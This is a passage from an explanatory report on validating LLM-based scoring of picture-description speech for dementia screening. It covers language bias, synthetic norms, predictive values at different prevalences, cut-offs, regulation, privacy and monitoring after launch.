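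The case for adjusting scores is stronger for language background. Venkatachalapathy and Smith accept that adjusting for variables unrelated to disease improves accuracy. Learning English later in life can lower a score without any change in cognition, so the lower score isn't evidence of dementia.

### Other languages and other pictures

Speech recognition is often less accurate in languages other than English. Haghbin and colleagues found that Whisper's word error rate was 13% for English, 35% for Spanish and 86% for Mandarin in samples of the PREPARE recordings. They checked only nine Mandarin recordings, but an error rate near 86% would leave an LLM little accurate text to score.

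Their classifiers could adapt to Mandarin, given suitable data. The team retrained both models on 51 speakers from the Chou corpus, in which people with MCI or normal cognition describe pictures of a father with a baby, a night market and a park. Both models reached an F1 of about 0.83, compared with roughly 0.70 from flagging everyone, but the test set had only 19 people.

Translating an LLM prompt is easier than retraining a classifier, but neither the Sheffield study nor the PREPARE analysis tested it. There are several reasons to expect problems:

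- Spanish speakers often leave out subject pronouns because the verb shows who is acting, so an English rule about unclear pronouns won't fit.
- "He" and "she" sound the same in Mandarin. The speech recogniser has to guess which character to write, and a wrong guess looks like the speaker's mistake.
- A content-unit list that accepts "stool" but rejects "chair" needs a new ruling wherever another language divides furniture differently.
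- Translating the transcript into English can add missing pronouns and repair broken sentences, which removes evidence of impairment.

A developer should have fluent speakers of each language rewrite the scoring rules, not just translate them. Bilingual raters can then score a sample of original transcripts and compare their scores with the LLM's. Each language also needs its own norms, because the same content takes more words in some languages than in others.

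The scene may be unfamiliar to some people. Someone who has never seen a cookie jar may say the boy is reaching into a cupboard, and lose credit for reasons unrelated to memory or language. Developers can check for this by comparing healthy people from different backgrounds who have the same total score. If one group misses "cookie jar" much more often, that unit probably depends on cultural knowledge. Dropping the unit is simpler than replacing the picture, but a picture with many such units needs replacing. The Chou corpus and the Cantonese norms both use other pictures.

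### Norms written by a language model

Collecting norms for every language and level of schooling is expensive, so some researchers have asked whether an LLM could generate them. In *Towards Synthesizing Normative Data for Cognitive Assessments*, Yan, Chotkowski and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the Cookie Theft picture and the age, gender, MMSE score and diagnosis of real Pitt participants. Using a detailed prompt that listed typical features of MCI and Alzheimer's disease, they asked it to write what each person might say.

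The synthetic descriptions had a realistic average length, but their lengths varied too little. The middle half of healthy speakers in Pitt used between 72 and 132 words, with a median of 92. The middle half of synthetic healthy speakers used between 93 and 113 words, with a median of 102.

Norms have to show how much healthy people differ from one another. If description lengths are roughly bell-shaped, a healthy person who uses 60 words is about 0.7 standard deviations below the real average, which is unremarkable. Against the synthetic norms, the same person is about 2.8 standard deviations below average and looks severely abnormal.

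Some of the healthy speakers GPT-4o simulated also mentioned a swing, two people walking or a man mowing grass, none of which are in the picture. Classifiers trained on the synthetic descriptions and tested on real ones had an AUC of 0.57, close to chance, compared with 0.78 for classifiers trained on real descriptions.

Yan and colleagues nevertheless suggest using synthetic descriptions to fill in for under-represented groups, but their own results are a reason not to do this for norms. The profiles they gave GPT-4o didn't include education or language background, so the study doesn't show whether an LLM can reproduce the effects of either. Newer models would probably write more convincing descriptions, but developers would still have to record real Somali speakers or people without schooling to check whether the descriptions are accurate for those groups.

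Synthetic descriptions are still useful for testing software before real recordings are available. They can't replace recordings from the 200 or so healthy people needed in each group to estimate the false positive rate reasonably precisely, or from the impaired people needed to measure sensitivity.

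## Setting a cut-off and using the score in practice

When the software flags someone, the clinician needs to know how likely that person is to be impaired. This depends partly on how common impairment is among the people tested, as the MMSE example in the first section showed. In a typical study sample, about half the people are patients.

### What a flag means at different prevalences

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are impaired. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared people who are not. If $Se$ is sensitivity, $Sp$ is specificity and $\pi$ is the prevalence (the share of people tested who are impaired), then

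$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se \cdot \pi}{Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)} \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{Sp\,(1 - \pi)}{Sp\,(1 - \pi) + (1 - Se)\,\pi}$$

Xu and colleagues' results for Claude's ratings on ADReSS imply that the system flagged 19 of 24 patients and cleared 22 of 24 controls. At the same rates, if 50 people in a group of 1,000 were impaired, it would flag about 40 of them, along with about 79 people who were not impaired.

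| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not impaired | 79 | 871 | 950 |

Only 40 of the 119 flagged people are impaired, a PPV of about one in three. In a sample where half the people are impaired, the same system would have a PPV of nine in ten. The NPV among the 1,000 people is about 99%, but 95% of them are unimpaired, so a negative result lowers a person's chance of being impaired from 5% to about 1%.

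Prevalence rises steeply with age. The first three rows below use the USPSTF's American estimates for dementia.

| People tested | Prevalence | PPV | Impaired among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 65–74 | 3.2% | 24% | 0.7% |
| Ages 75–84 | 9.9% | 51% | 2.4% |
| Ages 85 and over | 29.3% | 80% | 8.6% |
| Half-and-half study sample | 50% | 90% | 19% |

All these figures are optimistic, because most ADReSS patients had clear dementia and a screening programme would include milder cases. They are also very uncertain, because with only 24 controls the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 98%. At a prevalence of 5%, that range alone would put the PPV anywhere from about one in seven to two in three. If the false positive rate were 33%, as in the Sheffield study's multilingual group, only about one flag in nine would be correct.

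### Moving the cut-off

A developer can catch more impaired people by flagging less extreme scores, but this also flags more healthy people. Mekulu and colleagues give results at two cut-offs for their eight-input classifier, which flags anyone whose predicted probability of dementia is above the cut-off. At 0.37, sensitivity was 90% and specificity 65%. At 0.25, specificity fell to 55% and sensitivity "remained above 90%". For 1,000 people with 50 cases, that means:

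| Cut-off | Impaired people flagged | Healthy people flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 45 | 333 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 45 to 50 | 428 | about 10% |

The lower cut-off flags another 95 healthy people and finds at most five more cases. Mekulu and colleagues favour high sensitivity because follow-up assessments can correct false positives. That is reasonable only where there are enough clinicians to do them. Even at the higher cut-off, clinicians would have to examine 378 people to find 45 cases.

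The best cut-off depends on how bad each error is. If finding an impaired person does $B$ times as much good as a false alarm does harm, then flagging someone is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + B}$$

where $p$ is the person's probability of impairment. If $B$ is 9, the system should flag anyone with a probability above 10%. The value of $B$ is a judgement for clinicians and patients, and it depends on what the clinic can offer the people it finds.

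This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the people given a probability of 10% really are impaired. A model trained to treat the two groups as equally common, like the one from Mekulu and colleagues, will give probabilities that are far too high for screening. Developers can correct for this by converting the probability to odds and rescaling:

$$\text{odds in the clinic} = \text{odds from the model} \times \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

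A predicted probability of 0.37 is equivalent to odds of 0.59. At a prevalence of 5%, the corrected odds are 0.031, a probability of about 3%. Using 0.37 as the cut-off would therefore make sense only if finding one case were worth about 32 false alarms. The correction assumes that the model was calibrated for a sample split evenly between patients and healthy people, and that both groups score in the clinic as they did in the study.

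Developers should choose the cut-off on one set of people, then measure sensitivity and specificity on another set without changing it. Small samples make the choice unstable. If a developer sets the cut-off to classify 90% of 50 healthy people as unimpaired, its position depends on the scores of the five who look most impaired.

Repeated testing adds false alarms. With a specificity of 92%, about 34% of healthy people would get at least one flag in five yearly tests if the errors were independent. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, because their accent or way of speaking doesn't change. Fewer people would be affected, but each would have several wrong results that seem to confirm one another.

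### What should follow a flag

A failed transcription can look like impairment, so someone should first check the recording and transcript. The next step could be a brief conventional test. In the example above, the speech score flags 40 impaired and 79 healthy people. If all of them then took the MMSE, with the pooled sensitivity of 0.89 and specificity of 0.90 from the first section, about 35 impaired and 8 healthy people would go on to a specialist. The PPV would rise from 34% to about 82%, but the share of impaired people found would fall from 79% to 70%.

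The real gain would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. Someone with little schooling, for example, may do badly on both.

The clinician also has to look for other explanations for a flagged score. In a consultation response published with the UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence Map on Population Screening for Dementia* (2025), the Down's Syndrome Association lists conditions that people mistake for dementia, including depression, bereavement, hearing or sight loss, infection, thyroid disease and side effects of medication. The list concerns adults with Down's syndrome, but these conditions can affect anyone. Several are treatable, so a flag can be useful even when the person doesn't have dementia.

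A false alarm can frighten a healthy person and use up a specialist appointment, but there is little direct evidence on how much harm false positives do. According to the USPSTF, some studies found more stress and depression among people who knew they had a diagnosis of cognitive impairment, while others found no such link. Insurance is another worry, since Saunders, Haider and colleagues (2026) say in *The collection of speech data for the assessment of cognition remotely* that it is unclear how much people would have to disclose to insurers about speech-based findings.

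False reassurance is most dangerous for people who already have symptoms. In a memory clinic where half the patients are impaired, the ADReSS figures imply that about one in five of those who screen negative would be impaired. A person whose only difficulty is with recent memory may describe the picture normally. A negative result should therefore never be a reason to skip an assessment that a clinician would otherwise have arranged.

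A result that reads "Possible dementia detected" is misleading when two in three flagged people are unimpaired. A better message would give that proportion and explain what happens next. Saunders and colleagues recommend explaining speech results the way clinicians explain blood pressure or cholesterol, including what a trend over time means. They found no consensus on whether people tested remotely should see their own results, although older adults in their Colombian and Brazilian work wanted to.

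### When to return no score

A language model will usually produce a rating even for a transcript that is too poor to rate, so the software around it needs rules for withholding a score.

| Problem | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sound | Loud background noise, or many words the recogniser is unsure of | Move the microphone and record again |
| Too little speech | Less speech than the people in the validation study produced | Give the standard prompt, then arrange an assessment in person |
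| Language or background outside the validation study | Ask before the test | Use a test with suitable norms |
| Someone else speaking | Speaker labels, or comparison with an earlier recording | Repeat the test with staff present |
| Unusable model output | Missing ratings, or quotations that aren't in the transcript | Run it again, then have a person score it |

Commercial products already set limits of this kind. Canary Speech sells software that analyzes a patient's speech during an ordinary appointment and returns results for MCI and Alzheimer's disease. Its model card specifies 40 seconds of the patient's voice, a microphone within three feet of the mouth, and patients aged 50 or older unless a clinician strongly suspects impairment. A 40-second minimum would be a problem for picture descriptions, since the French recordings in the first section averaged only 44 seconds.

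People who say too little to score are more likely to be impaired, so the software mustn't treat "no score" as "cleared". The published accuracy depends on how researchers count these people. Suppose 10 of 100 impaired people say too little to score, and the system flags 72 of the other 90. Sensitivity is 80% if the researchers leave out the 10, 72% if they count them as missed, and 82% if the clinic refers all 10 for assessment. A study should report how many people had no score and how it counted them.

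The language rule is based on experience. In Taiwan, Saunders and colleagues observed that models trained on limited Mandarin data can wrongly flag many people when applied to a broader population. They consider speech recognition and language analysis incomplete for Taiwanese, and for Twi in Ghana.

Testing at home brings other problems. Some participants who couldn't work the software asked their grandchildren to take the test for them. Others took it several times, and some couples shared one email address, which mixed up their results. Saunders and colleagues suggest checking voices automatically, identifying people by more than an email address, and closing the test for about a month after each attempt. They also suggest having everyone read a standard paragraph before the picture appears, to check whether the microphone and room are good enough.

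### What screening bodies recommend

Neither the American nor the British screening body recommends testing everyone over a certain age. As the first section explained, the USPSTF found too little evidence to decide either way. The UK National Screening Committee recommends against screening. It restated that position in November 2025, citing the lack of an accurate and reliable test and the limited treatments (*Minutes published of UK NSC November 2025 meeting*, 2026).

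The British evidence map found 45 new studies of screening tests and 51 of treatments, but none of the treatment studies involved people whose MCI was detected through a population screening programme. An earlier review for the UK National Screening Committee found that the best cut-offs were uncertain and that most people under 85 who screened positive did not have dementia. The ADReSS calculation also gives a PPV of about half or less for people under 85. The Alzheimer's Society and Alzheimer's Research UK both endorsed the recommendation, but asked the committee to review the evidence every year instead of every three years.

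The American update has no clear date. AcademyHealth (2026) reports in *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* that the task force met in November 2026 to consider recommendations for the first time since March 2025, after cancelled meetings and staff losses. The agenda covered cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression, but not cognition. The update's outcome matters commercially because most American insurers must cover services that receive one of the task force's top two grades.

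The argument for screening is that doctors miss many cases of dementia. The USPSTF cites estimates that 29% to 76% of patients with dementia are unrecognised in primary care. Earlier detection could reveal treatable causes and give families time to plan. But the only screening trial the task force identified, with 4,005 people, found no difference in quality of life, health care use or advance planning after a year, and no increase in depression or anxiety. The trial is weak evidence about both benefits and harms, because two-thirds of those who screened positive refused further assessment and 42% of the quality-of-life data were missing at 12 months.

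Both recommendations concern people without recognised symptoms. A speech score would probably be better used first to help assess people who see a doctor about memory complaints, since impairment is more common in that group. This use needs its own validation because the comparison group would be people who worry about their memory but turn out to be unimpaired. They may be harder to distinguish from impaired people than the very healthy volunteers in most corpora are.

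### Studies in ordinary care

There is little evidence from ordinary care. Saunders and colleagues state that no large-scale studies exist on using speech to assess cognition at a public health level. NIHR ARC Greater Manchester, a British research collaboration, looked for evidence on one digital platform for tracking cognition and found none showing that screening people with it affects their health.

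*Developing a Multimodal Screening Algorithm for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Early Dementia* (Zolnoori, 2026) describes an ongoing home-care study in New York. The plan is to record three routine conversations between each patient and a nurse, then combine the speech with nursing notes and standard assessments. By July 2025, 114 patients had completed cognitive testing, 55 with MCI or early dementia and 59 without impairment. The protocol mentions early analyses in which models that combined data sources did better than those that used only one, but final accuracy results are not yet available.

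The design makes an important improvement on Pitt by excluding people with moderate or severe impairment. But it also has features that could make the results look better than they would in practice. Nearly half the participants are impaired, so the study's PPV won't apply to all home-care patients. Cases are expected to score about 16 to 25 on the MoCA and to show at least slight impairment on a clinical rating, while controls must score 26 or more and show none. A real screening service would also have to classify patients who fit neither description, such as someone who scores 24 but has a normal clinical rating.

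Conversation during home visits is also harder to transcribe automatically than a picture description. The nurses spoke a median of 842 words per visit and the patients 589, so errors in separating the speakers could seriously affect the results. A research assistant attends each visit to operate the microphones, but a routine service would have to manage without one.

The evidence for screening from sound alone is somewhat more developed. The American Dental Association summarises a study in *JAMA Neurology* in which passive analysis of speech predicted cognitive impairment, mainly from pitch, timing and variability, and the researchers reproduced the result in an external cohort. This supports analysing how people speak, but it isn't evidence for scoring the content of their picture descriptions.

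### Regulation in the US, the EU and the UK

Registration with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts a company and its product on the agency's list, but it doesn't mean that the agency has reviewed the evidence or approved the product. In 2022, Aural Analytics announced FDA registration of Speech Vitals, its speech analysis product, as a "computerized cognitive assessment aid". This category is for software that helps a clinician judge how well someone is thinking, and it doesn't cover diagnosis.

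Clearance is a stronger status because the company has to show the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The Hospitalist reports that CognICA, a five-minute iPad test, has FDA clearance and a European CE mark and is used in Britain's National Health Service. NeurologyLive (2026) reports that in 2026 the FDA cleared VoxNeuro's software, which analyses electrical activity in the brain, for use alongside standard cognitive assessment, not as a standalone diagnostic. Neither product scores speech, so these clearances don't show that a speech score works.

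In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation generally places software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before the manufacturer can apply a CE mark. Great Britain has its own regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, but still accepts many CE-marked devices. In all three places, requirements depend on the intended use, so the same program may face different requirements as a research tool and as a product doctors use to decide whom to refer. A developer who builds a screening product on a general-purpose LLM can't rely on the LLM's provider to have validated it for that use.

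### Voice recordings and health-data rules

Privacy rules can determine which model a clinic can use. Because of these rules, Xu and colleagues could not send the W-ADRC recordings to Claude or GPT-4o, so they used the weakest of the four language models on the clinic data most like real screening. A developer can avoid this by running a larger open model locally or by signing a contract with a provider that meets health-data rules.

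Transcribing locally and sending out only the text would expose less, because a voice can identify a person even when the recording contains no name. People describing a picture of a kitchen say little about their own lives, but any personal remarks still need to be removed. Saunders and colleagues also describe altering the voice while trying to preserve its clinical features, and training models across hospitals without moving the recordings. A clinic that wants to rescore old visits after a model change has to keep the recordings, so it should tell patients how long it will store them and why.

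Data protection rules vary by country. The EU and UK apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Brazil has a similar law. The United States has no federal equivalent, but its Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers information handled in health care.

Consent is harder when a person's ability to give it may decline. Saunders and colleagues describe the Scottish practice of confirming at every research visit that the person is still willing to take part. They also support advance directives, in which people in the early stages of dementia record their wishes about future research. They suggest that including people unless they opt out, instead of asking them to opt in, may raise participation. An opt-out approach is hard to reconcile with the clear consent that they say the GDPR requires for collecting speech.

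### Reporting standards

Four checklists cover most of what a study of a speech score should report.

| Checklist | Used for | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| STARD (2015) | Diagnostic accuracy studies | How people entered the study, the reference standard, whether the cut-off was fixed in advance, and a table of test results against diagnoses |
| STARD-AI (2025) | The same studies when the test uses AI | Details of the datasets and the AI system, and checks for bias between groups |
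| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Models that predict a diagnosis or outcome | How the developers built the model, and how well calibrated its probabilities are |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early trials with real clinicians and patients | How people used the system, and what errors and harms occurred |

Following these checklists would have settled several doubts about the picture-description studies. Under STARD, researchers should report the number of people at each stage, which would have shown whether the automatic-transcript results from Xu and colleagues cover all 48 ADReSS test speakers or only 45. They should also report how they handled missing and inconclusive results, which for a speech score include every recording the software did not score. A complete report can still describe a weak study, because the checklists cover what researchers disclose, not how well they designed the work.

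### What to monitor after launch

The easiest figure to watch is the share of people flagged. In the 1,000-person example it is about 12%, so a clinic that tests 200 people a month should expect around 24 flags, usually varying by chance between 15 and 33. Forty flags in a month should be investigated, as the cause could be a new microphone, a software update or a change in who is taking the test.

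Clinics should track the share of recordings without a score just as closely, and break down both figures by site, language, age, sex and education. They should also transcribe a few recordings by hand each month to check the word error rate, and rescore a fixed set of old transcripts to detect any change in the model.

Measuring accuracy is harder, because usually only flagged people get a full assessment. If many of them refuse it, the PPV among those who attend may not apply to the rest. Missed cases are even harder to find. In the example, 10 of the 881 cleared people are impaired, so assessing a random 200 of them would find only two or three. Checking health records for later diagnoses is cheaper, but it takes years and misses people who are never diagnosed.

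The clinic should decide before launch what would make it stop using the score, such as a false positive rate above an agreed limit in any group. It also needs to name someone with the authority to switch the system off. It needs to keep a list of everyone tested since the last successful check, so that staff can contact people whose results may have been wrong.
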